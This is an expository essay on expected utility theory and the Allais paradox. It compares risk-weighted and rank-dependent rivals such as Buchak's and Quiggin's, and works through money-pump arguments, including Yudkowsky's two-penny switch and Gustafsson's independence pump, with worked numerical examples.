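# Dominated Strategies and the Price of Departing from Expected Utility

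## Expected utility, the Allais choices and dominated strategies

Expected utility theory is the standard account in philosophy and economics of rational choice when outcomes are uncertain. It says that a rational agent ranks gambles by the probability-weighted average of how much it values their outcomes. The idea has roots in the seventeenth century and took its modern form in 1944, when the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern derived it from a few conditions on preference. Within ten years, the French economist Maurice Allais had published a pair of choices in which many people violate one of those conditions without feeling they have made a mistake.

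Defenders of expected utility theory have a practical answer to Allais. They argue that if an agent ranks gambles in some other way, its own preferences can lead it into a strategy that another available strategy beats whatever happens. The strength of this answer depends a good deal on what we mean by "utility", "can be represented as maximising" and "dominated".

### Gambles and utilities

A gamble is a set of possible outcomes together with their probabilities: a 50% chance of $100, say, a 30% chance of $300 and a 20% chance of $200. Outcomes need not be money. In principle an outcome takes in everything the agent cares about in how things turn out. A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for the outcomes the agent prefers, and the expected utility of a gamble is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its utility:

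EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker who thinks rain is 60% likely. Carrying an umbrella and staying dry has utility 5 for her, whether or not it rains. Getting wet has utility 0, and staying dry with her hands free has utility 10. Taking the umbrella is therefore worth 5, and leaving it at home is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. If the utilities were instead 4 for carrying the umbrella, 2 for getting wet and 8 for staying dry without it, her order of preference would be the same, but taking the umbrella would be worth 4 and leaving it 4.4, so she should leave it at home. The right choice therefore depends on the size of the gaps between the utilities as well as the order of the outcomes.

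Few people could report those gaps by looking inward. Von Neumann and Morgenstern, and the philosopher Frank Ramsey before them, proposed inferring the gaps from preferences between gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses the example of someone who prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. She can have either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and the chance of Cardiff is adjusted until she is indifferent. If that happens at three quarters, Bangkok is three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff, so the utilities of Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff can be 0, 0.75 and 1. The numbers 1, 4 and 5 would work equally well because the gaps between them have the same proportions, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit both measure temperature. A utility of 4 means nothing on its own, and it can't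 be used to compare one person's enjoyment of Cardiff with another's.

In the 1650s, Blaise Pascal judged gambles over money roughly by their average payout, as Buchak recounts in *Decision Theory*. Daniel Bernoulli objected in 1738 that an extra ducat is worth less to a man the more ducats he has. Suppose a ticket costs 9,000 ducats and gives an even chance of 20,000 or nothing. It pays 10,000 on average, but Bernoulli thought that a rich man would be sensible to buy it and a pauper would not.

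Bernoulli proposed that utility is the logarithm of total wealth. An even chance of two fortunes is then worth the square root of their product. A man with 1,000,000 ducats who buys the ticket will end up with 991,000 or 1,011,000, which is worth about 1,000,950 for certain to him, so he gains by buying. A man with 10,000 ducats will end up with 1,000 or 21,000, which is worth only about 4,583 for certain to him, less than half of what he started with.

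Expected utility theory has therefore allowed for the diminishing value of money since long before it had axioms. An agent can maximise expected utility and still choose a smaller certain sum over a gamble with a much higher average payout. So diminishing value alone can't explain the Allais choices, though a common first reaction is that they only show a fifth million to be worth less than the first.

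### Four axioms and a theorem

Averaging utilities needs a justification, because an agent could instead look at the worst case or give extra credit for safety. Von Neumann and Morgenstern asked which patterns of preference an averaging rule could reproduce, and they used four axioms to describe them.

The first is completeness, which means that for any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. This is a stronger requirement than it sounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether an agent must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. The second is transitivity, which means that if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.

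The third axiom is continuity. If A is better than B and B is better than C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. However bad C is, a small enough chance of it is worth taking to get A instead of B. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* describes someone who violates this axiom because he prefers two candy bars to one but will not accept any chance of sudden death, however small, to get the second. Many people sympathise with him. The usual reply is that the same people will cross a road to pick up a $10 bill, even though crossing carries a small risk of death.

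Most of what follows concerns the fourth axiom, independence. Suppose an agent prefers gamble L to gamble M. Under this axiom, if each is mixed with the same third gamble N, with the same probability, the agent should prefer the mixture containing L. For example, it should prefer "heads L, tails N" to "heads M, tails N", whatever N is. This is intuitive because the agent gets N either way if the coin lands tails. If the coin lands heads, it gets either L or M, and it prefers L.

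Von Neumann and Morgenstern also assumed that the agent treats a gamble whose prizes are other gambles as equivalent to a one-stage gamble with the same overall chances. For example, a half chance of a half chance of a prize counts as a quarter chance of it.

Their theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expectation ranks gambles exactly as the agent does. The holiday example shows roughly why. Suppose the traveller has a gamble with an even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam. Continuity guarantees that she is indifferent between Bangkok and some chance of Cardiff (with Amsterdam otherwise), and for her that chance is three quarters. By independence, she can replace Bangkok with that chance of Cardiff inside the gamble without making the gamble better or worse. She then has a three-eighths chance of Cardiff and otherwise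 Amsterdam. Every gamble over the three cities can be reduced in the same way to some chance of Cardiff, and she prefers whichever gives her the larger chance. That chance equals the gamble's expected utility, which here is ½ × 0.75 + ½ × 0, or three eighths, so she ranks gambles by their expected utility.

None of this requires the agent to calculate anything. The theorem shows that an observer could represent the agent's preferences as maximising expected utility. As Buchak notes, it holds even for an agent whose utility function is opaque to her. Encyclopedia.com's *Decision Theory* accordingly treats expected utility as a way of assessing the results of decision procedures, not as a procedure that anyone must adopt. That an agent can be described this way also doesn't mean that she has a utility function in her head. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an agent who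 fits this description will also fit others, on which she has different degrees of belief and does not maximise expected utility.

The theorem also implies that if an agent's preferences violate any of the axioms, no utility function can represent them as maximising expected utility. The dispute over whether a rational agent must maximise expected utility is therefore a dispute over whether it must obey the axioms. Allais challenged the independence axiom.

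### The Allais choices

Allais's original 1953 lotteries used chances of 10%, 11%, 89% and 90%. The following version, from Eliezer Yudkowsky's Arbital essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, is easier to work with. An agent chooses between 1A and 1B, and then separately between 2A and 2B.

| Gamble | Chance of $5 million | Chance of $1 million | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
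| 1A | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 1B | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| 2A | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2B | 45% | 0% | 55% |

Many people who face choices like these take 1A and 2B, a combination economists call Allais preferences. The reasons they give tend to sound sensible. In the first pair, they can have a million for certain, and it would be awful to turn that down and get nothing. In the second pair, they may well get nothing whatever they choose, and giving up five percentage points of probability seems minor when the prize is five times as large.

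No utility function fits it. Write u₀, u₁ and u₅ for the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. Preferring 1A to 1B means

u₁ > 0.9u₅ + 0.1u₀

and preferring 2B to 2A means

0.45u₅ + 0.55u₀ > 0.5u₁ + 0.5u₀.

Subtracting 0.5u₀ from both sides of the second line and doubling what remains gives 0.9u₅ + 0.1u₀ > u₁, which contradicts the first line. The algebra assumes nothing about the three utilities, not even that more money is better, so the diminishing value of money cannot reconcile the pattern with expected utility. Yudkowsky also made this point in an earlier post, *The Allais Paradox*, with prizes of $24,000 and $27,000.

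The doubling step can be explained with a fair coin. On heads the agent gets nothing, and on tails it plays the first pair. An agent who intends to take 1A on tails has a 50% chance of $1 million, which is 2A. One who intends to take 1B has a 45% chance of $5 million, which is 2B. The second pair is thus the first pair played with probability one half. Independence, with "nothing" as the third gamble, requires that the coin not change the agent's preference, but it does for the typical chooser. Moving from A to B reduces the chance of winning by a tenth in both pairs, but going from 100% to 90% feels different from going from 50% to 45%.

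It is the combination that breaks the axiom, and either choice is unobjectionable by itself. Rearranging the first inequality gives the condition for taking 1A:

u₅ − u₁ < (u₁ − u₀) / 9

The agent should take 1A if the last $4 million would add less than one ninth as much utility as the first $1 million. The same condition applies to 2A, so the agent should choose A both times or B both times.

One ninth is a demanding threshold. On Bernoulli's logarithmic curve, anyone who owns more than about fifty cents should take 1B. Choosing 1A makes sense only if the value of extra money falls faster than that. Suppose, for example, that a person's shortfall from complete satisfaction is inversely proportional to her wealth. If she starts with $50,000, the last $4 million adds only about a twenty-fifth as much value as the first million, so she should take both 1A and 2A. Many people may be like her,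 and their mistake, if it is one, would be taking 2B.

### Three kinds of dominance

So far, the only objection to the Allais chooser is that she violates an axiom, and she can dismiss that. The objection that she chooses a dominated strategy is meant to be harder to dismiss, because it relies only on what she already wants.

The simplest form of dominance is dominance in every state. One option dominates another in this sense if its result is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. For example, a ticket that pays $11 on heads and nothing on tails dominates one that pays $10 on heads and nothing on tails.

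Stochastic dominance depends only on the chances of the prizes, not on which state brings which prize. One gamble stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of outcome, and a higher chance for some level. For example, a ticket that pays $11 if a fair coin lands tails stochastically dominates one that pays $10 if it lands heads. The first ticket does not dominate the second in every state, because the second pays more on heads. Any option that dominates another in every state also dominates it stochastically.

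Expected utility maximisers who prefer more to less always respect stochastic dominance, as the textbook *Dynamic Programming* (2024) explains. One can see it by writing the expected utility of any of the Allais gambles in steps:

EU = u₀ + (u₁ − u₀) × (chance of at least $1 million) + (u₅ − u₁) × (chance of $5 million)

Both brackets are positive for anyone who prefers more money to less, so raising either chance without lowering the other raises the total. But the requirement is far weaker and less disputed than the four axioms. Christian Tarsney, in *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), calls it "almost entirely uncontroversial" and observes that the best-known rivals to expected utility theory also satisfy it.

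Neither gamble dominates the other in either Allais pair. 1A gives a 100% chance of at least $1 million, against 90% for 1B, but only 1B gives a chance of $5 million (90%). In the second pair, 2A gives a 50% chance of at least $1 million, against 45% for 2B, but only 2B gives a chance of $5 million (45%). Someone who takes 1A and 2B has therefore not chosen a dominated gamble on either occasion. If her preferences harm her, the harm has to come from somewhere else, and the natural place to look is a series of choices that build on one another.

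A strategy specifies what the agent will do at each choice it faces. It is dominated if another available strategy would leave the agent better off in some respect it cares about and worse off in none. Yudkowsky's example in the Arbital essay is Alice, who starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then an orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples, and finishes with 5 apples and 1 orange. If she had made no trades, she would still have 8 apples and 1 orange.

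Each of Alice's trades makes sense on its own, since one person might reasonably give four apples for an orange and another might reasonably give an orange for two apples. But together the trades leave her with fewer apples and the same number of oranges, so she ends up worse off whatever an orange is worth, as long as she prefers more apples to fewer. The argument appeals to people who distrust axioms because it shows that Alice does badly by her own standards, without assuming anything about what she should value.

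Yudkowsky holds that Allais preferences are in the same position as Alice, and that any agent who cannot be viewed as an expected utility maximiser is using a dominated strategy somewhere. The philosopher Elliott Thornley replies, in *There are no coherence theorems*, that no theorem establishes this general claim. But suppose that the Allais chooser, at least, does lose something by having her preferences. People often give up money for things that matter to them, and nobody thinks them irrational merely because they end up with less of it. Is it always irrational, then, to accept a loss for the sake of such preferences?

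## Rules that favour certainty without choosing a dominated option

Whether a loss is worth accepting depends partly on its source, and a taste for certainty need not cause a loss in any single choice. Some rules for ranking gambles favour certainty and reproduce the Allais choices, yet never lead to choosing a stochastically dominated gamble. The obvious way of building in a taste for certainty does lead to dominated choices, so these rules are not the ones most people would think of first.

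### Distorting each probability

The obvious way is to keep the form of expected utility but put a distorted probability in place of each real one:

V = w(p₁)u(x₁) + w(p₂)u(x₂) + … + w(pₙ)u(xₙ)

Here w(0) = 0 and w(1) = 1, but w can be nonlinear in between. To make certainty attractive, we could use w(p) = p², which reduces every probability between 0 and 1. For example, a probability of 1/2 counts as 1/4.

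Suppose utility equals the number of dollars. A guaranteed $100 scores 100. A coin flip that pays $101 on heads and $102 on tails scores ¼ × 101 + ¼ × 102, or 50.75. The agent therefore takes the $100, even though the coin flip pays more however it lands. The weights on heads and tails add up to only a half, so splitting one certain prize into two nearly identical ones cuts its score by about half.

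Bending w the other way, so that small chances count for too much, also leads to dominated choices. If w(p) is the square root of p, a 20% chance of $100 scores 44.7, while a 10% chance of $99 plus a separate 10% chance of $98 scores 62.3. The agent prefers the second option, although the overall chance of winning is the same and both prizes are smaller. Whenever w(p) + w(q) differs from w(p + q), someone can construct a case like this by splitting a prize and changing the amounts slightly, so only undistorted probabilities avoid the problem.

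The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky faced this difficulty in prospect theory, their 1979 account of how people actually choose, in which people overweight small probabilities and underweight moderate and high ones. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) explain that the original version could handle the problem by assuming an editing phase, in which people discard transparently dominated gambles before scoring the rest. For gambles that are certain to pay something, the 1979 theory also counted the smaller prize in full and applied a distorted weight only to the excess of the larger prize over it. The coin flip then scores $101 plus a fraction of a dollar, and the agent chooses correctly.

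Gambles with some chance of paying nothing still depended on the editing, which some authors criticised. One reason to criticise it is that it can make preferences intransitive. This happens if we add a 5% chance of $240 to the square-root example. The new gamble scores 53.7, and it neither dominates the other gambles nor is dominated by them. The agent prefers the $99 and $98 prizes to the 5% chance of $240, and prefers the 5% chance of $240 to the 20% chance of $100. But if it compares the 20% chance of $100 directly with the $99 and $98 prizes, it notices the dominance and chooses the 20% chance of $100, which completes a cycle.

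### Weighting the chance of doing at least this well

The economist John Quiggin published a better repair in 1982. He left the chance of each separate prize alone and distorted the chance of doing at least as well as a given prize. Expected utility, written in steps, multiplies each step up in utility by the chance of getting at least that far, and Quiggin's rule applies a function r to those chances. With the outcomes in order from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ, a gamble scores

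u(x₁) + r(p₂ + … + pₙ)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + r(p₃ + … + pₙ)[u(x₃) − u(x₂)] + … + r(pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

where r(0) = 0, r(1) = 1 and r rises in between. If r(p) = p, this is expected utility. Economists call rules of this kind rank-dependent utility, because the weight on an outcome depends on its rank among the possible outcomes as well as its probability.

The philosopher Lara Buchak adopted the formula in a 2013 book under the name risk-weighted expected utility. Easwaran (2026) points out in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* that the two rules are formally identical, but Quiggin meant his to describe how people choose, while Buchak means hers to describe how they may rationally choose. Tversky and Kahneman also adopted Quiggin's method in 1992, applying it separately to gains and losses, so they no longer needed the editing phase to rule out dominated choices.

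With r(p) = p², the coin flip now scores 101 + ¼ × 1, or 101.25, which beats the certain $100. The agent is still cautious, giving the worse result a weight of three quarters and the better result one quarter. But the weights always add up to one, so splitting a prize doesn't reduce the total weight.

The rule respects stochastic dominance however sharply r bends, for the same reason that expected utility does. If gamble G dominates gamble H, the weight on each step is at least as large for G as for H, and larger on some step, because r is increasing. Every step has positive height, so G scores higher.

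It matters that r never goes flat. In the extreme case where r(p) is 0 for every p below 1, the agent considers only the worst possible outcome. It is then indifferent between a ticket that pays $1,000 on heads and one that pays $10 on heads, since both may pay nothing. Easwaran shows that even this much caution can be made compatible with dominance by letting the weights run to infinity instead of stopping at 1. The worst outcome then takes priority over all the others, but every other outcome keeps some positive weight. Stochastic dominance therefore barely limits how cautious an agent may be.

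### The classic Allais gambles

The classic version of the Allais choices is easiest to follow as a lottery with 100 tickets, one of which the agent holds.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| 3B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| 4A | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| 4B | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

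Most people prefer 3A to 3B and 4B to 4A. Within each pair, tickets 12–100 pay the same whichever gamble the agent picks. Tickets 1–11 pay the same in 3A as in 4A, and the same in 3B as in 4B. Independence therefore requires the agent to choose A in both pairs or B in both pairs.

The literature on Buchak's theory has a stock character, Rhoda, who uses r(p) = p². Suppose that her utilities for nothing, $1 million and $5 million are 0, 1 and 2. Her scores are:

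- 3A: 1
- 3B: 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901
- 4A: 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121
- 4B: 0.10² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.02

She takes 3A and 4B, as most people do. Eulalie, who has the same utilities but maximises expected utility, takes 3B and 4B.

In both pairs, moving from A to B lowers the chance of at least $1 million by one percentage point and adds a 10% chance that the prize rises to $5 million. Rhoda values that 10% chance at 0.01 in both pairs, but she values the lost percentage point at 0.0199 when the chance falls from 100% to 99% and at only 0.0021 when it falls from 11% to 10%.

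The result holds for a wide range of utilities. Rhoda makes the Allais choices as long as the last $4 million is worth between 0.21 and 1.99 times as much to her as the first million. Eulalie takes B in both pairs if the last $4 million is worth more than a tenth as much to her as the first million, and A in both if it is worth less.

However, Rhoda does not reverse her preference in the version with chances of 90% and 45%. Squaring keeps equal ratios equal, so 0.9² is 81% of 1² and 0.45² is 81% of 0.5². If she prefers a 90% chance of $5 million to a certain $1 million, she must also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The same is true if r is any other power of p. A reversal requires the same proportional cut in probability to reduce r by a larger proportion when it starts from certainty. The function r(p) = p/(2 − p) has this property. Suppose the last $4 million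 is worth a fifth as much as the first million, so that the utilities are 0, 1 and 1.2. The certain million scores 1, and the 90% chance of $5 million scores 0.982. At the lower chances, the million scores 0.333 and the $5 million scores 0.348. Risk-weighted expected utility can therefore fit both versions, but a function that fits the classic one may not fit the other.

Rhoda still accepts a restricted form of independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Buchak's axioms include a version that applies only when the possible events rank in the same order, from worst to best, in all the gambles in question. The Allais gambles don't meet this condition, because ticket 1 does worse than tickets 12–100 in 3B but better in 4A. Rhoda cares about which tickets are the unlucky ones, and changing what tickets 12–100 pay changes which ones those are.

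### Buchak's case for caring about the spread

A rule that avoids dominated gambles could still be foolish, because a rational agent may have no good reason to give worse outcomes more weight than their probability warrants.

Two coffee drinkers both prefer one cup for certain to a coin flip between two cups and none. One of them can't tolerate more than a single cup. The other would enjoy the second cup as much as the first, but she doesn't like to give up a guaranteed cup unless the possible gain is very large. An expected utility theorist has to give both drinkers a utility function on which the second cup adds less than the first, which seems to be false of the second drinker. Buchak can describe her accurately, with a linear utility function and a nonlinear risk function r.

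Some theorists would reply that utilities are only numbers that summarise preferences, so it makes no sense to say that the second drinker "really" values both cups equally. That is a fair reply in the coffee example, because a single preference for the certain cup fits a curved utility function. But it doesn't help with a full set of Allais preferences, which no utility function fits.

Buchak's more general argument is about what it takes to pursue one's ends well. An agent's ends determine how good each outcome is, and its evidence determines how likely each outcome is. In Buchak's view, this leaves open how far to trade a better worst case against a better best case. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak counts the answer as a third attitude, alongside utilities and degrees of belief. For Easwaran, an improvement in one of a gamble's possible outcomes must count in the gamble's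 favour, but nothing in the idea of taking means to one's ends requires it to count in exact proportion to the outcome's probability.

The argument persuades only those who think the question is open. A defender of expected utility will say that probability already measures how much an outcome should matter, and that Rhoda counts bad outcomes twice, once in their low utilities and again in their extra weight. Buchak would answer that utility measures how bad an outcome is, while r measures how much it matters that things could go worse instead of better. Neither side can settle this by appealing to dominance in a single choice, because neither Rhoda nor Eulalie would choose a dominated option there.

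### Pettigrew on estimates

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has tried to find another kind of dominance that does separate Eulalie from Rhoda. (He also argues that Rhoda can be seen as maximising expected utility if outcomes are described in more detail, which Buchak denies.) Suppose an agent can bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet. A winning bet is worth 100 units of utility, a losing bet nothing, and not betting 50. Eulalie values all three options at 50. Rhoda values each bet at 25 and not betting at 50.

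Pettigrew treats these values as estimates of how the options will turn out and scores each estimate by its squared distance from the truth. If the coin lands heads, Eulalie is off by 50 on each bet, for a total score of 5,000. Rhoda is off by 75 on one bet and 25 on the other, for a total of 6,250. The totals are the same if the coin lands tails, so Eulalie's estimates are closer to the truth either way. Pettigrew proves that for any non-maximiser, some other set of estimates is closer to the truth whatever happens.

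Buchak replies that a set of estimates is dominated here, but Rhoda does not choose a dominated option. She declines to bet, which is a perfectly good choice. Buchak also says that Rhoda would object to the scoring, because she thinks accuracy about bad results matters more than accuracy about good ones. On Buchak's view, an option's value measures how well it serves the agent's ends compared with the alternatives, and is not an estimate of how the option will turn out.

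The result in this example depends heavily on the scoring method. If we measured error by plain distance, Rhoda and Eulalie would tie at 100 each, whichever way the coin landed. Squaring penalises large errors more heavily, and the single number with the smallest average squared distance from 0 and 100 is their average. Someone who doubted that agents should value a gamble at its average would have little reason to accept this way of measuring error. Buchak does concede, though, that her theory is incompatible with the attractive idea that an agent who values an option is simply trying to be accurate about it.

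### Briggs on simplifying decisions

In *Costs of abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle* (2015), the philosopher Rachael Briggs mainly argues that agents like Rhoda can end up with dominated strategies when they face several choices in a row. She also raises a more practical worry, that Rhoda will find even single decisions harder because she cannot break them into parts.

Suppose Rhoda faces a coin toss that gives her a fixed amount of utility on tails and a further gamble on heads, with an even chance of 0 or 10 units. The certain amount on heads that would be exactly as good for her as the further gamble depends on what tails pays. It is about 4.2 if tails pays 10 and 2.5 if tails pays nothing. For Eulalie it is 5 in both cases, so she can work out the value of the further gamble once and use it anywhere.

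Briggs illustrates the problem with a decision about whether to buy a frozen yogurt. The yogurt may be cursed, and it may come with a free topping that may contain a suspect additive. Eulalie can average over the toppings and consider only how good the yogurt is if it is cursed and how good it is if it is not. Briggs argues that Rhoda cannot, because the weight she gives each possibility depends on everything else that might happen.

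Buchak shows that Rhoda can treat a group of outcomes as a unit if no outcome outside the group ranks between its members. In the coin example, her further gamble is worth 4.2 whether tails pays 10, 20 or 1,000, because all of these are at least as good as anything she could get on heads. In the yogurt example, every cursed yogurt is worse than every uncursed one, so she can consider the curse separately. She can't separate the yogurts with toppings from those without, because some of each are cursed. Buchak suggests that this may not be a bad thing, since anyone buying a possibly cursed yogurt ought to be thinking about the curse.

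That is a good answer for the yogurt, but many real decisions can't be divided so conveniently. The outcomes of an ordinary choice about money are mixed up with uncertainty about health, work and family, and few of them will rank clearly above or below everything else. Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, raise a related objection to the theory's best-known success. The Allais calculation treats "$1 million" as a final outcome with a definite utility, but a person who receives $1 million still faces a lifetime of further uncertainty, so even 3A is a gamble over many possible lives. Thoma and Weisberg find that, on one natural way of writing the Allais gambles at this larger scale, Buchak's model comes out risk-seeking instead of risk-averse.

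This is more serious than the problem with the yogurt, because Buchak's case relies heavily on the Allais choices. If the theory fits those choices only when we ignore the rest of the agent's life, they support it less than they first appear to.

### How far from expected utility?

The dispute so far has been about whether independence holds, but one can also ask how badly people violate it. Chambers and Echenique (2026), in *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon*, begin with a pair of choices that Kahneman and Tversky made famous. Most people prefer a certain 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. The second choice offers the same prizes as the first with the chances divided by four, so switching from the 3,000 to the 4,000 violates independence.

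Chambers and Echenique model a typical chooser with a version of prospect theory whose parameters come from earlier experiments. If they raise the 25% chance to 27%, the model predicts that the chooser will prefer the 3,000 both times, and the reversal disappears. Even raising it to 25.3% would be enough.

Chambers and Echenique then relax the independence axiom in general. Suppose an agent is indifferent between two gambles, and each is mixed with the same third gamble. Under strict independence, the agent must be indifferent between the mixtures when the mixing probabilities are equal. Under the relaxed axiom, the probabilities that make it indifferent may differ by up to some small amount ε. They prove that if this holds for every mixture, and the preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, then some expected utility function lies close to a function that represents the agent's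 actual preferences. If both functions are scaled from 0 to 1, the gap between them is always less than εn², where n is the number of possible prizes. A related condition on compound gambles gives a tighter limit of ε(n − 1).

The theorem needs a value of ε that holds for all gambles, and the two-point adjustment repairs only those four, so it does not show that ε is 0.02 for real people. Rhoda needs a larger value. For her, $1 million for certain is as good as a 70.7% chance of $5 million. If she reduced compound gambles in the standard way, an even chance of $1 million or $5 million would be as good as an 85.4% chance of $5 million. She actually rates it no higher than a 79.1% chance, so her ε must be at least 0.06.

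When ε is small, an agent that used the nearby expected utility function would do almost as well by its own standards as if it followed its actual preferences. In any single choice, it could lose at most twice the gap between the two functions.

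## How a sequence of choices turns a taste for certainty into a sure loss

The typical Allais chooser takes 1A over 1B and 2B over 2A, and neither choice is a dominated gamble. She can still lose money for certain if she makes the choices in sequence. A coin flip can turn the second Allais pair into the first, so that a 50% chance of $1 million becomes a sure thing. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Zut Allais!*, summed up the difficulty as "one time's certainty is another time's probability". If her preference changes when the gamble does, someone can charge her both before and after the flip.

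### The two-penny switch

Yudkowsky's demonstration uses a switch with two positions, A and B. In the Arbital version, the switch starts at A, and a dealer will flip a fair coin in one minute. If it lands heads, the agent gets nothing. If it lands tails, she plays the gamble the switch points to, either 1A (a certain $1 million) or 1B (a 90% chance of $5 million).

Before the flip, the position of the switch decides whether she holds 2A or 2B. She prefers 2B, so when the dealer offers to move the switch for a penny, she pays. Suppose the coin lands tails. She now has a 90% chance of $5 million, but for another penny she can move the switch back and have $1 million for certain. She prefers that, so she pays again.

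If she had never touched the switch, she would have had nothing on heads and $1 million on tails. Touching it left her one cent worse off on heads and two cents worse off on tails, so leaving it alone dominates what she did. Her attitude to risk doesn't affect this comparison, and neither does the value she places on $5 million, because she never plays for it.

Yudkowsky's original version, in *The Allais Paradox*, uses a hundred-sided die instead of the coin, and the game continues only if the die shows 34 or less. So the agent loses one cent 66% of the time and two cents 34% of the time.

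### Looking ahead

Yudkowsky asks his readers whether they would still pay for the switch if he had told them the whole plan in advance. They should not, because an agent who thinks ahead knows that she will move the switch back if the coin lands tails. Paying the first penny would leave her with 2A minus a penny or two, when she could have 2A for free, so she doesn't pay.

In this way of reasoning, called backward induction, the agent predicts her later choices and uses those predictions to decide what to do now. The agent who lost two cents chose myopically, treating each choice as if it were the only one. She would still have lost the money if she had started on the best available plan, which was to move the switch to B and leave it there, without asking whether she would carry it out. She would have paid the first penny intending to follow the plan, and then paid the second.

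A money pump is a series of offers, each acceptable to the agent, after which the agent has paid for something it could have kept for free. *Money-Pump Arguments* counts one as evidence against an agent's preferences only if the agent knows the whole series of offers in advance. An agent who loses money to a better-informed dealer is not necessarily irrational. By that standard, the two-penny switch shows only that someone with Allais preferences ought to plan ahead.

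But even with foresight, she doesn't get 2B, which she prefers before the flip. She has to settle for 2A because she can't trust herself to leave the switch at B. She would gladly pay a penny to have someone lock it there.

### A pump that works on an agent with foresight

Gustafsson's independence money pump takes advantage of this. It descends from a decision tree that the economist Peter Hammond used in the 1980s in a broader argument for expected utility theory. (*What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?* criticises Hammond's argument but goes on to develop a related one.)

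The agent starts with 2B, arranged as a coin flip that gives her nothing on heads and 1B on tails. The dealer tells her everything that will happen. She can pay $1 now to have the dealer leave her with this gamble. If she declines, the dealer will flip the coin and, if it lands tails, offer to swap her 1B for 1A at no charge.

The tree begins with her choice between paying and declining. If she pays, a coin flip gives her nothing on heads and 1B on tails, with $1 taken off every result, and she has no more choices to make. If she declines, she faces the same coin flip. Heads again gives her nothing, but tails lets her choose between keeping 1B and swapping it for 1A.

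She works backward from the second choice, where she would swap because she prefers 1A to 1B. Declining to pay therefore gives her nothing on heads and $1 million on tails, which is 2A, while paying gives her 2B minus a dollar. She prefers 2B to 2A, and a dollar is too little to reverse that preference when millions are at stake, so she pays.

| Plan | Heads (50%) | Tails, and 1B would win (45%) | Tails, and 1B would lose (5%) |
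|---|---|---|---|
| Pay $1 | −$1 | $5 million − $1 | −$1 |
| Decline, then keep 1B | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| Decline, then swap for 1A | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |

She ends up with the first row, which pays a dollar less than the second in every column. She could have had the second row for free by saying no twice.

An agent with less foresight would have kept her dollar. She would have declined, intending to keep 1B, then changed her mind on tails and ended up with 2A without paying. Gustafsson's pump works on people who predict their later choices, while the switch works on those who don't.

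The dealer could also charge much more than a dollar. The chooser from the end of the discussion of the classic Allais gambles weights chances by r(p) = p/(2 − p) and values the last $4 million at a fifth of the first million. To get rid of the later offer, she would let the dealer cut her chance of $5 million from 45% to about 43.5%, an average loss of about $76,000.

Arguably, she does nothing wrong by paying. Given what she will do on tails, she can't get 2B for free, so 2B minus a dollar is the best she can do. Gustafsson accepts this kind of point about the first choice in a money pump. He objects instead to her preferences, which are the reason she can't count on herself to say no twice.

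Her preferences conflict even if nobody charges her the dollar, though the charge turns the conflict into a measurable loss. Gustafsson (2020), in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, reduces the tree to a coin flip followed, on tails, by a free choice between 1A and 1B. Before the flip, she prefers the plan of taking 1B, since she prefers 2B to 2A. After tails, she prefers to take 1A. She must then either take 1A, and so follow a plan she ranked below another one open to her, or take 1B against her preference at the time.

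### Paying to avoid free information

If she had declined to pay the dollar, she could have chosen between 1A and 1B after seeing the coin. By paying, she settles on 1B before seeing it, so she spends a dollar to decide without information she could have had for free.

An expected utility maximiser would never do that. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that such an agent can't expect to do worse by looking at free evidence before choosing. Suppose the evidence may turn out in several ways, and write P(e) for the probability of result e and EU(a | e) for the expected utility of option a once the agent has seen e. Then

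Σ P(e) × [highest EU(a | e)] ≥ highest [Σ P(e) × EU(a | e)]

where each "highest" picks out the best option. On the left, the agent can choose a different option for each result. On the right, it has to choose one option for all of them. Since it could always ignore the evidence and choose the same option every time, the left side can't be smaller. The theorem assumes that looking is free and doesn't itself affect the outcomes, and that the agent will go on revising its beliefs properly and maximising expected utility afterwards.

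Suppose Eulalie, the expected utility maximiser, has utilities of 0, 1 and 1.2 for nothing, $1 million and $5 million. Then 1B is worth 1.08 to her and 1A is worth 1, so she takes 1B. If she could find out first whether 1B would win, she would take 1B when it would and 1A when it wouldn't. That plan is worth 0.9 × 1.2 + 0.1 × 1, or 1.18, so the information is worth 0.1. Seeing the coin in Gustafsson's pump neither helps nor harms her, since she takes 1B whenever she has the choice.

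By contrast, the Allais chooser with the same utilities, and with r(p) = p/(2 − p), gets 2B if she commits before the coin flip and 2A if she waits to see the coin. She scores 2A lower than 2B (0.333 against 0.348), so free information makes her prospects worse by her own measure.

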